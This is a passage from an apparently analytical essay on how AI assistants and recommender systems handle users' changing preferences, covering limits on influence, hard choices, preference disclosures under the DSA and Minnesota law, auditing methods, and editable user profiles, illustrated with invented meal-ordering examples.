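The first four have formulas. For inner coherence, the system adds up the disagreement between layers over time. Suppose Alice would choose the burger 80% of the time if she followed her passing wants, but only 20% of the time if she followed her values. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, this disagreement is 0.28, where 0 means complete agreement and 1 means complete disagreement.

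The conditions work best together. Reflective endorsement alone would allow the system to convert Bob, because he would approve of the conversion once he believed. Epistemic integrity rules it out because it relies on false beliefs. Derek would learn nothing false by becoming a poet, but he would regret it, so reflective endorsement rules out that change. A warm chatbot could make people want more of its company without giving them false beliefs or causing regret, and then only the limit on influence would restrain it.

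That limit needs some revision because it adds up the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step, so a small lasting change can use more of the allowance than a large temporary one. Suppose Alice's liking for burgers would stay at 5 out of 10 without the assistant. If the assistant moves it to 5.1 for a year, the daily distances add up to 36.5, compared with 30 if it moves her liking to 8 for ten days.

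Kanwal and Tran add a second limit to control the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each step instead. With a cap of 1, the assistant could move Alice one point overnight but could not move her 1.1 points even over ten years. Comparing each day's distance with the previous day's would come closer to measuring speed.

The formula also compares average preferences. If a feed is equally likely to lower Alice's liking to 2 or raise it to 8, the average is still 5, so the formula detects no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the feed's effect because it compares all the ways her preferences might develop.

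Designers could correct these formulas without giving up the approach, but choosing the baseline and the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor's baseline might be a human tutor rather than no tutor. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide for someone with an addiction, whose preferences would develop badly if left alone. They don't present the conditions as the only correct ones or as a complete solution, and they want the strictest requirements for the systems with the most influence.

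### Leaving hard choices to the person

All of these proposals eventually reach cases where each option has something in its favour and no rule determines which is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, wants machines to recognise such cases and bring in a human. She calls the options in a hard choice "on a par", meaning they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) gives the example of choosing between careers as a commercial lawyer and a philosopher.

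A small improvement can distinguish parity from a tie. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter, but it wouldn't settle a hard choice. Chang argues that the difficulty doesn't come from missing information and that the way the options compare never justifies flipping a coin. In her philosophical work, she holds that people can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason for it.

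This idea fits some conflicts between selves well. If Alice would value her stomach operation differently before and after it, there may be no correct way to weigh the two valuations against each other. The assistant can explain the options and let her decide what kind of life to commit to. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang, with UK government research funding, to design AI systems around this idea.

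In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at a 2026 conference, Wang (2025) argues that AI agents built to optimise can't identify hard choices. If a system combines pay, interest and free time into a weighted score and gives both careers 7.0, the extra £500 raises law's score to 7.1, and the system treats the choice as easy. Some systems avoid weights by listing every option that no other option beats on all objectives. But such a list can include both saving a stranger's life and eating a slice of cake, because the cake tastes better, even though hardly anyone finds that choice hard.

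Wang explores using an ensemble, or group of models, to solve this problem. A simpler safeguard would be to try several reasonable sets of weights and ask the user when they lead to different choices. The two sets used earlier for Alice's burger gave totals of −0.2 and +1.4, so her assistant would ask her. This test can't distinguish a hard choice from uncertainty about the right weights, but asking is sensible in both cases.

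Asking a person isn't always possible. A self-driving car has to balance safety against comfort many times a minute, and Wang argues that human involvement is not enough in many such settings. Asking also isn't always worth the trouble. Wang thinks it is fine to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if the choice is hard in Chang's sense.

Changing preferences add another difficulty, because the assistant partly determines Alice's answer about the burger by choosing which day to ask her. It could ask her on several days, or let her decide in advance when it should ask, but the designer would still have to choose a default for users who never specify a time.

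### What designers have to decide

None of the proposals meets all four demands.

| Proposal | Tracking change | Choosing between selves | Judging influence | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-preferences | Needs another method | Works unless they conflict too | Works unless the system has changed them | Must predict how each person will change |
| Informed preferences | Covers change through learning | Works if one self is mistaken | Favours informing over misleading | Must guess what nobody can observe |
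| Role norms | Expected, but no method given | Depends on the role | Forbids manipulation without defining it | Tells the assistant to admit doubt |
| Kanwal and Tran's conditions | Built into the model | Gives the final self a veto | Needs a baseline and limits | Several quantities are hard to measure |
| Hard choices left to the person | Needs another method | The person decides when asked | Needs another method | Must recognise which choices are hard |

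A designer can combine them. An assistant could follow role norms, give users relevant facts, respect their meta-preferences, stay within a limit on influence and ask about hard choices. But the designer would still have to make several decisions that the proposals leave open:

- Which preference wins when two conflict, and for how long.
- Which influence the system may use, and what baseline the developer will measure it against.
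- Whether the system acts, waits or asks when it is unsure.
- When it asks, and what it does if the user doesn't answer.
- Who can change these rules, and when they come up for review.

Every system has built-in answers to most of these questions, even if nobody chose them deliberately. For example, a feed trained on clicks favours what the user wants at each moment, even if the feed created that desire. One reason to disclose such a choice is that users can't object to it if the designer leaves it inside a reward function.

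The decisions for Alice's assistant could fit in a few sentences. It follows her 24-hour rule, and after that it follows her latest request. It may suggest other meals but must not play on her health worries or try to soothe them. It asks her to review the rule once a month, in the morning, unless she picks another time.

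## Writing a disclosure of the preferences a system assumes

With a little more detail, those sentences about Alice's assistant would be a preference disclosure, which states which preferences a system assumes, how it arrived at them and what it leaves out. Every developer has to simplify what people want, so developers should at least state the simplification.

### Where the proposal comes from

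Nobody seems to have set out the whole proposal in one place, but several researchers have argued for parts of it. Carroll and colleagues give the main reason for it, which is that current training methods leave unstated whose evaluation counts when a person's preferences change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask researchers who aim to serve changing preferences to be clear about what this requires. Kanwal and Tran want developers to state which changes in a person they count as improvements.

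*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) adds a political reason to be precise. If developers leave the target of alignment vague, a judgement that suits one group can appear to hold for everyone. The paper also warns that precise language won't settle which values should govern a system.

Many developers might struggle to write such a disclosure. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that researchers justify recommender systems on the grounds that they satisfy users' preferences, but have no explicit theory of which preferences matter for people's welfare. If so, a company asked which preferences its platform serves might have no answer to disclose. Having to write the disclosure would still be useful, because someone at the company would have to choose which preferences the platform should serve.

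*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that users should be able to see and correct what a system has inferred about them. That requires an individual profile, which the next section covers. A system-level disclosure instead describes the rules the system applies to all its users.

### What existing documents disclose

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed disclosure format. A Reward Report describes what a learning system optimises, and the developers keep updating the report while the system is in use. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents Reward Reports as companions to two older kinds of document, datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models.

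Several fields of a Reward Report are relevant to changing preferences. Developers state how far ahead the system plans, which affects its incentive to influence people. They list the measures that make up the reward and any they monitor but leave out, and explain why. They also record which changes in the world the system takes into account and which they treat as drift with outside causes. For a video feed, that entry could show whether the developers think the feed changes what viewers like. Other fields cover known failures, how often the system retrains, whether users can contest its decisions, and which events would prompt a revision. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation.

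They tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve from user feedback. Meta had already published the language model and its model cards, but the Reward Report raised further questions, including whether Meta judged the chatbot by conversation length and what output would make the company take it offline. The first question matters because a chatbot can lengthen conversations by making people want to talk to it more. But the format has no field for stating which of a user's preferences should count when they change over time. Meta could have answered every question without stating whether it gave more weight to what users wanted before they started chatting or to what they wanted a month later.

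Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is legally binding but less demanding. It requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language (quoted in Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024). The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. According to *DSA decoded*, by the law firm Freshfields, platforms don't have to describe every parameter, and search engines are exempt from this part of the duty.

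A platform can therefore comply without revealing what it optimises. A 2021 draft would have required platforms to state the objective and the relative weight of each parameter, as *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) reported. The minimum list in the final article includes neither. This omission is serious because the same data can serve very different objectives. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of two systems with identical traffic models that suggest different routes because one minimises travel time and the other minimises fuel. A feed that uses viewing history could likewise be designed to keep people watching or to find videos they will be glad they watched.

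The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes a stricter reading of the article. Platforms would publish every source of data they use for ranking and the complete list of weights for the whole system. They would also publish how they measure long-term value to users, meaning how well the results fit people's considered wishes for the future, and how they evaluate the teams that build the recommender. The team evaluations may be the most revealing, because engineers who are rewarded for raising daily viewing time will probably pursue that even if the company's stated goal is long-term satisfaction.

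In the United States, the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), effective July 1, 2025, comes closer to requiring a preference disclosure. Its section on *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to explain how they assess users' "expressed preferences" about content and how heavily they weight those preferences against other signals. Platforms must also describe any product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including how it affected users' exposure to content that went against their expressed preferences.

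The act's *Definitions* limit expressed preferences to considered, specific and unambiguous indications of what a user wants. Comments, reshares and time spent on a post don't qualify, so a platform can't present an hour of viewing as an hour of requested content. But the definition sets no time limit, so a request from three years ago could count as much as one from yesterday. *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, a 2026 amendment, keeps these duties and adds one on age estimation from July 2027.

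AI developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the deeper goals behind a request, and directs the model to care about the user's long-term well-being. It accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from steering users to pursue the models' own agenda, and a revision in October 2025 added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

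These documents address the conflict between immediate and long-term wishes more directly than Article 27 does, but they leave the model to judge how to weigh them in each conversation. Nobody could tell from either document whether an assistant built on these models would order Alice's burger on Thursday. The documents also describe what the developers intend, and a model may behave differently.

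### A disclosure for a meal-ordering assistant

A usable disclosure needs an entry for each choice that affects whose preferences the system follows and how well it follows them. The example below uses invented figures and describes an invented assistant that orders meals for Alice and several hundred thousand other people.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence used | Past orders, star ratings and direct instructions. An instruction overrides any pattern in the orders. |
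| Time window | Orders and ratings lose half their weight every 30 days. Instructions keep their full weight until the user cancels them. If the remaining weight adds up to fewer than five new orders, the assistant asks what the user likes. |
| Whose judgement counts | The user's latest request, unless it breaks a rule that the user has set. The assistant then refuses for 24 hours, after which the user can cancel the rule. |
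| What it leaves out | Why the user chose a meal, who else was eating, meals bought elsewhere, and how long the user looked at a photograph. |
| Known error rate | In a test with 400 users, the first suggestion matched the meal they wanted 74% of the time. For the 60 who had recently changed their diet, the figure was 55%. Users who answered the same question twice agreed with themselves 86% of the time. |
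| Possible influence | Familiar meals come first, which may narrow people's tastes. Over six months, users ordered from nine restaurants on average, compared with 12 for a group that saw restaurants in random order. |
| Date and revision | December 1, 2026. The company reviews the statement every six months, and whenever it changes the time window or the error rate rises by three points. Old versions stay online. |

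The time window is the easiest entry to turn into a prediction. An order placed d days ago has a weight of

(1/2)^(d/30)

so a choice made 90 days ago counts one eighth as much as one made today. Suppose Alice has ordered a meal every day for years and becomes a vegetarian overnight. After 30 days, half of the total weight will still come from her meat-eating days, and after 100 days about a tenth will. The disclosure explains why the assistant keeps suggesting chicken. It also gives her a remedy, since a direct instruction takes effect immediately.

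The half-life affects only how much orders count relative to each other, so it is not enough by itself. If Alice stops using the assistant for 90 days, each of her old orders loses seven eighths of its weight, but the proportions among them stay the same. An assistant that used only these proportions would assign the same confidence to its estimate of her tastes as on the day she stopped.

This is the reason for the rule about five orders. A daily user's past orders have a combined weight equal to about 44 new orders, which falls to five after 94 days away. Someone who orders once a week starts at only 6.7, so the assistant will ask after 13 days away. The company might decide that this is too often, but anyone can work it out and complain.

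Users can learn which mistakes to expect from the entry on what the assistant leaves out. If Alice orders four curries while a friend is staying with her, the assistant will treat the orders as evidence of her own tastes. Few people would guess this from a statement that the assistant "learns what you like".

The 74% is closer to the practical limit than it looks, because users agreed with themselves only 86% of the time. The figure for people who have changed their diet shows the system's weakness better, although with 60 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 68%. An average over all users would hide this weakness, because most people in the test had not changed their diet.

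Most users need a shorter version. Luria (2022), in *This is Transparency to Me*, worked with 30 social media users to design reports on recommendation algorithms. The users disliked phrases such as "to improve user experiences" and wanted specific statements and examples of how the system had arrived at a particular recommendation. The meal assistant could tell Alice that it suggested ramen because she ordered it four times last month, and that it gives older orders less weight.

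Developers also need to decide when to show the disclosure. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) surveyed people about system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot. 59.8% wanted to see this information when they first used the system, 54.6% when it changed, and 54.6% in the settings at any time. Respondents disagreed about how much detail to show, with 27.0% choosing the complete prompt and 22.8% a summary. The meal assistant could therefore show two or three sentences at first use, keep the full table in its settings, and notify users when an entry changes.

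### Checking a disclosure against behaviour

An auditor can check many of these entries by changing one input and observing what the assistant does. To check the half-life, the auditor creates test accounts, each with five salad orders dated today and a different number of curry orders dated 90 days ago. Each curry order should keep an eighth of its weight, so 40 of them should balance the five salad orders. The assistant should suggest salad first when there are fewer than 40 curry orders and curry first when there are more. If the suggestion switches at around 20 instead, the old orders are keeping a quarter of their weight and the real half-life is 45 days.

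The auditor should keep the location and time of day the same, and swap the two dishes in half of the accounts in case the assistant favours curry for some other reason. Backdating orders requires the company's help. An outside researcher could place real orders and wait 90 days, which is slower but harder for the company to interfere with.

The same approach can reveal an input the company claims not to use. Suppose the auditor sets up 400 identical accounts and lingers on photographs of burgers in half of them. If burgers then come first for 31% of those accounts and 20% of the others, the difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19. The assistant is almost certainly using viewing time, and the disclosure is false. If the figure were 20% for both groups, the auditor could rule out a large effect but not one of a few percentage points.

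An auditor can check whose judgement counts with a short script. The auditor sets a rule against burgers and asks for one, then 25 hours later cancels the rule and asks again. The assistant should refuse the first request and accept the second.

Tests that change one input at a time can mislead. Viewing time might matter only for people who never leave ratings, and then test accounts with ratings would show no effect. The company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. An auditor with access to the company's systems can reduce both problems by replaying the histories of consenting real users with one item changed.

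The entry on influence is harder to check, because it requires a comparison over months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run experiments of at least 12 months in which one group of users keeps the same recommender design throughout. Platforms would publish the results, and an independent auditor would check them. Such an experiment can show whether a year of design changes left people less satisfied. But the comparison group still gets recommendations, so the experiment can't show what people would have wanted without a recommender.

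Auditors have done much less than this. The DSA requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) examined most of the first round. It found limited testing, a failure to set audit criteria, and a surprising reluctance among auditors to test recommender systems or form opinions on them. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that platforms and auditors defined key terms differently, so an audit's findings depended partly on which firm carried it out.

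Vague duties probably contributed to this. An auditor can check a stated 30-day half-life, but can't do much with a statement that viewing history is "important". Better disclosures won't solve everything, though. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, told AlgorithmWatch (*How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*) that even with full access, it isn't yet clear how an audit would work or what it would report. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes building each audit around a specific risk, in a form that allows comparison with earlier audits of the same platform. Dated disclosures would help with that comparison, because an auditor could see whether the assistant's behaviour had changed when its description hadn't.

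### Objections to disclosure

Hardly anyone reads this kind of document. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The people in *Who Controls the Conversation?* asked for much more information than these shoppers read, but they were only describing what they would like to have available.

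A few readers can still be enough to find a mistake. If one in a thousand of a service's two million users reads its disclosure, one of those 2,000 readers may be a journalist or a dietitian. Their complaints could lead to a correction that helps everyone, but only if the company is willing or obliged to fix the fault. Having some readers also doesn't entitle the company to treat the other users as having agreed to anything.

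A company might use its disclosure to shift responsibility onto users. There is some evidence that disclosure can make the disclosing party behave worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised failed to discount it enough. A warning about a payment differs from a statement about assumed preferences, but a company that has disclosed a 55% success rate for people on new diets might feel less pressure to improve it.

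The law would have to prevent this by holding the company just as responsible for harm after it discloses a fault as before. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, doubted that transparency alone would do much, and concluded that the DSA's duties would not prevent ideological bias or distorted competition and might remain "a paper tiger". The weak first audits are consistent with that prediction.

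Luria lists companies' worries that spammers will exploit the disclosed details and competitors will copy them. The risk from spammers depends on the system. A feed that ranks posts by everyone's reactions is easy to exploit with fake accounts. The meal assistant learns each person's tastes from that person's own orders, so a restaurant that placed fake orders from other accounts would not change what Alice sees. A company can also keep its fraud detection secret, or show it only to auditors, and still publish the half-life and the rule about conflicting requests. Some weights are already public, including the extra weight that X gives to replies.

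Platforms have also cited users' privacy in resisting calls for more transparency, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*. Privacy is a good reason not to publish individual histories, but a system-level disclosure contains no information about any particular person, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold it.

The hardest objection is that a learned system may have no description that is both short and accurate. Luria notes that social media companies have sometimes admitted that they don't fully understand their own algorithms, and that Twitter asked outside researchers to help find harms in its systems. If a language model reads Alice's order history and picks her dinner, the 30-day half-life may be only an instruction that the model follows loosely. The actual weight of an old order might depend on how unusual the dish was or how she described it.

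A developer can measure how good the description is by having someone who has only the disclosure and a user's history predict the assistant's first suggestion in 1,000 cases, then publishing how often the predictions are right. If they are right 70% of the time, and always guessing the user's most frequent meal would be right 50% of the time, the disclosure is informative but leaves a lot out. If the predictions are right no more often than that guess, the developer should remove the half-life from the disclosure and instead publish the results of the salad and curry test, which would be accurate for the cases tested even if nobody could explain them.

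## Showing users their assumed preferences and letting them correct them

The disclosure for the meal-ordering assistant explains its rules, but not what the assistant has inferred about Alice. It may have inferred that she loves curry from the week her friend came to stay. She needs to see her profile to find that out, and changing the profile has to change her suggestions.

A scrutable user model is a record of a user's assumed preferences that the user can read and correct, and the corrections change what the system does. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, distinguish scrutability from two weaker properties, justification and transparency. A justification gives a plausible reason for a recommendation, which may have little to do with how the system chose it. A transparent system accurately shows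 how it chose, but may not let users change anything.

### Correcting an outdated preference

Suppose Alice spent the spring saving for a house and mostly ordered cheap meals. A good correction would go through six steps:

1. The assistant infers a preference. Of Alice's 40 orders between March and May, 36 cost less than $12.
2. It puts the inference into words that are specific enough to be wrong. "You prefer meals under $12" is better than "You appreciate good value", which hardly anyone would dispute.
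3. It shows her the sentence with the reason and the dates: 36 of 40 orders, March to May, never confirmed.
4. It accepts a correction. Alice writes, "That's out of date, we've bought the house." This doesn't tell the assistant whether price has stopped mattering, so it asks what limit she wants now. She answers, "$20 at weekends, but keep $12 for work lunches."
5. It acts on the answer. It shows her how Saturday's suggestions will change, and once she agrees it applies the new limits and gives the old entry an end date.
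6. Three months later, it asks whether both limits still suit her.

If Alice had said instead that she never cared about price and was ordering for her daughter, her orders would never have been evidence of her own tastes, and the assistant should have stopped using them to draw any conclusion about her. In the original exchange, the orders were good evidence of her preferences in the spring, and the assistant's only mistake was to apply them to the autumn. In both cases, the assistant must also record the correction, because if it only deletes the sentence, it could infer the same thing again that night from the same 40 orders.

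### Profiles made of readable statements

Balog and colleagues, who did this work at Google, built film profiles out of tags such as "science fiction". Ratings run from −1 to 1, and the weight of a tag is the average rating the person gave to films with that tag. For a pair of tags, the weight is the difference that the second one makes:

w(A and B) = average rating of films with both tags − w(A)

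Suppose someone's ratings of science fiction films average −0.4, but their ratings of the ones about space exploration average +0.5. The weights are −0.4 for the science fiction tag and 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 for the pair of tags, and the profile reads, "You don't like science fiction movies unless they are about space exploration." When the person corrects a statement about a tag, the system overwrites that tag's weight. Without such a profile, they would have to change many individual ratings to get the same result.

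Corrections are harder than they look, even in this simple model. If the person objects that she does like science fiction, the system can set that weight to 1. If it leaves the pair at 0.9, space films now get a combined weight of 1.9, far more than she asked for. If it recalculates the pair, the new weight is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which implies something she never said, that space exploration makes science fiction less appealing to her.

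In the experiment, 122 people rated between 20 and 80 films and, within about a day, saw five statements about their taste. They accepted 57% of the statements about one tag and 34% of those about two. In 36% of the one-tag cases, they accepted only the example, a film they had rated themselves. This can happen because a person may love *Aliens* but not violent action films in general.

The researchers also measured how much accuracy they lost by limiting the recommender to the five statements it showed. It scored 0.748 with those five and 0.782 with every statement it had derived, on a measure that is higher when films the person likes are near the top of the list. That loss is small, but both versions also used each film's overall popularity. Without popularity, they scored 0.543 and 0.663. A plain list of the most popular films scored 0.721, so the readable profile was contributing rather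 little.

Corrections made no significant difference to the score, which moved from 0.748 to 0.751 with popularity and from 0.543 to 0.530 without it. These results don't establish Balog and colleagues' conclusion that users could usefully correct the model. One likely reason for the weak effect is that the system replaced each rejected statement with the next one on its list, which the user had not checked. People accepted only about half of the statements they saw, so many of the replacements were probably wrong too.

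### A recommender that uses only the text

Google researchers later proposed a stronger design in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls language scrutable if it is short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly. One part of the proposed system turns a person's history into such a text, and another part recommends items using only that text. Because the user sees and can edit everything the recommender uses, a deleted preference cannot keep influencing recommendations through a hidden record.

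They illustrate the idea with an invented film viewer. The first profile includes a dislike of romantic comedies, and the system recommends *The Waterboy* and *The Green Mile*. The viewer edits the profile to say that they enjoy more refined romantic comedies, dislike most violent films, and like Pixar but have seen everything it has made. The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. The system could not have learned from high ratings for Pixar films that the viewer had already seen them all. A text profile can also record an aspiration that past behaviour would contradict, such as wanting to watch more documentaries.

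A short text leaves things out, though, and a long one is tiring to check. The user also can't see how the recommender interprets the words. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits to such texts have the intended effect. They added a sentence asking for more or less of a feature, then compared how the system ranked 100 films before and after. Half of the films in each list had the feature. They tried 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", with ten users each, for a total of 940 trials in each direction.

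When the edit was a request for less of a feature, films with that feature fell by only 1.3 places in the list on average, a figure converted from the published measure.

| Edit asking for less | Average movement in a list of 100 |
|---|---|
| A genre | Down 3.3 places |
| A content warning | Down 0.8 places |
| A content warning, when the system is told which films it applies to | Down 8.6 places |
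| Either, with a system that matches texts by similarity | Up 2.4 places |

The third row shows that much of the problem was missing information. The language model interpreted the request correctly, but a short description wasn't enough for it to determine whether a dog dies in the film. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and newer models would probably have more information about films. The last row has a different cause, which is that a profile mentioning dying dogs resembles the description of a film in which a dog dies, even if the profile contains the words "does not want". This is worse than no effect for a user who is trying to avoid something upsetting.

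Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, with an average fall of 1.9 places. Zhou and colleagues think this may be because rewriting removes older statements that conflict with the new one. Rewriting could also damage statements the user wanted to keep. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) checked for this in profiles of clothing shoppers, and two AI judges found that at least 98% of edits left the person's other preferences intact. Those edits were about colours and types of clothing, which are easier to isolate than a change such as becoming less strict about diet.

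### Seeing what a correction does

People correct a system differently when they can see the result. *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft study in which researchers asked people to spend five minutes choosing articles to read on a flight. Pressing "like" on an article could change a list of four recommendations. Depending on the version of the interface, people saw the change before they clicked, straight after, only after every third like, or never. Some versions also highlighted what had changed. The researchers analysed data from 567 online participants across seven versions and watched 11 more people try several versions in a laboratory.

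Eight of the 11 preferred to see the effect before committing, and nine preferred highlighted changes. Several had worried about permanently pushing their recommendations in the wrong direction. Online, people with the preview were more selective, and more often moved the pointer over "like" and then decided against it.

People gave the most likes when the list updated after a delay, averaging 7.5 and 8.5 per person in the two delayed versions, compared with about 4.8 when the list changed at once. Yet nine of the 11 laboratory participants liked the delayed version least. One explained, "I was trying to get my recommendations to change." A system that learned from those likes would have treated frustrated clicks as signs of enthusiasm.

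Schnabel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which feedback controls made people more satisfied even when the controls did nothing, so studies that only ask users how they feel are hard to interpret. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd found it valuable to describe what they wanted in their own words, relied less on ordinary filters, and reported no significant extra effort. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed another 19 people a mock-up of a video app. One setting let them choose whether recommendations should depend more on recent or long-term behaviour, and a diary linked their actions to later changes in the feed. These features helped participants understand how their actions shaped the feed and build trust in it. Both features suit people whose tastes are changing, but a mock-up can't show whether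 they would improve the feed.

### Feed controls and assistant memory in 2026

Instagram now shows users their inferred interests on a large scale. On its "Your Algorithm" and "Tune Your Explore" pages, users can read a list of these interests, add new ones and remove others. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying system in *CLEAR*. A language model proposes interests from recent activity, and the system then looks for events in the user's history that support each one. It displays only interests with at least three supporting events, a minimum the researchers chose. It stores users' corrections separately so that later inferences can't overwrite them.

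Meta asked 393 users to check 7,261 entries, and the users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% were subjects they had watched without interest, and 29% were passing interests. An entry with three supporting events is therefore enough to prove that someone watched a subject, but not that they want more of it.

The accuracy also came partly from leaving out interests. In an offline test, requiring three supporting events raised the share of listed interests that were correct from 69.9% to 77.4%, but cut the share of the person's interests that the profile captured from 46.2% to 28.7%. A language model produced the reference list for that test, so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off.

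Adding an interest had a clear effect on a user's feed. Among users who watched more than ten videos afterward, an average of 79.6% of the interests each user added were followed by a matching video later the same day. In a randomised test, switching off everything Meta had built to act on additions reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so the ordinary recommender would have delivered many of the matches anyway.

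The effect of removing a subject is harder to judge. An improved filter, which also demoted videos similar to the ones a user had rejected, reduced the reappearance of removed subjects by 11.8%. This is a relative figure, so a user can't work out from it how often a removed subject will come back.

Users had mixed reactions to videos that matched the interests they had added. They liked 11.55% of these videos and 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped the matching ones slightly more often and watched them for 10% less time. The matching videos may have been worse, or some users may have added an interest such as painting because they wanted to become interested in it, and then found that they preferred cookery. A system that relied only on viewing time would gradually undo such a request.

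The Instagram profile is not a text-only design. Users see a selection of their interests, while the recommender also uses other information that they can't read. *Shape Your Feed*, another Meta system, makes a similar compromise. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, let people type, speak or tap requests such as "less clickbait", and keep an editable profile of what they have asked for. A post that clearly conflicts with the profile is removed. The system ranks the rest by

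score = α × fit with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose a cookery post that Alice asked for has a fit of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.2, while a celebrity post has 0.1 and 0.8. If α is 0.5, the cookery post ranks higher, with a score of 0.55 against 0.45. If α is 0.3, the celebrity post ranks higher, with 0.59 against 0.41, even though Alice's profile is the same. Alice therefore can't tell from her profile alone how much her request counts. Xu and colleagues report that the system improved relevance and users' sentiment in tests on live traffic. The system also shows reasons such as "Because you asked for more" of a subject. However, one step adds related interests that the user never mentioned, and that wording would be false for those.

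Controls on other platforms are usually cruder. Guo and colleagues note that these controls commonly adjust topics defined by the company, accounts the user follows, or single items. They also cite a 2022 investigation in which the Mozilla Foundation called YouTube's controls ineffective.

According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), users of current platforms can read and delete what an AI assistant has stored about them. Alice could delete her $12 limit, but that would remove it for work lunches too. Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) didn't know they could manage memories at all. Others wanted to know why an assistant had used a memory in a particular answer, and one thought users should write the entries themselves because the assistant summarised too much.

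### When a user disowns the profile

Alice's assistant can't always assume that she is right about what she wants. If she deletes "wants to eat less fast food" when she is hungry on a Thursday, she may have changed her mind, or she may just want a burger that day.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personal AI adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and gives advice that narrows the gap. The adviser may block real growth if it "drops anchor" and holds on to the values the user started with, but it may help the user make excuses if it "chases the horizon" and adopts whatever they say now. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

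Lang gives three explanations for a user who rejects the adviser's description of them. The description may have been wrong from the start, the user may have changed, or the description may be accurate and the user may be denying it out of weakness of will or poor self-knowledge. If the user is sincere and knows themselves well, their wording helps distinguish the first two. "I have never cared about that" suggests an error in the profile, and "I no longer care about that" suggests a change. But people's memories of their own preferences are unreliable, as the jam tasters showed when they defended a choice they had never made. An adviser should therefore check a claim of "never" against what the user said at the time.

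Telling a real change of values from an excuse is harder. Someone might resolve to give away most of their income because they believe in utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. When the adviser tells them how much to give, they reply that utilitarianism demands too much. They may have found a good reason to reject the theory, or they may still believe it and not want to give that much. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself points to weakness, while feeling estranged from the old value points to real change. He accepts that neither sign is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but few readers would want an adviser to hold him to his earlier beliefs.

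Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out together what has changed. The adviser points out mismatches between the user's stated values, aspirations and behaviour, and both have to give reasons. Alice's assistant might say that in January she wanted to cook more but she has ordered in on 22 of the last 30 evenings, and ask whether the goal still matters to her. She could drop the goal, ask for help with it, or explain that her oven is broken. The user has to justify the claim that their values have changed, but not the values themselves. Abrupt and important changes with no obvious motive need more explanation than small ones.

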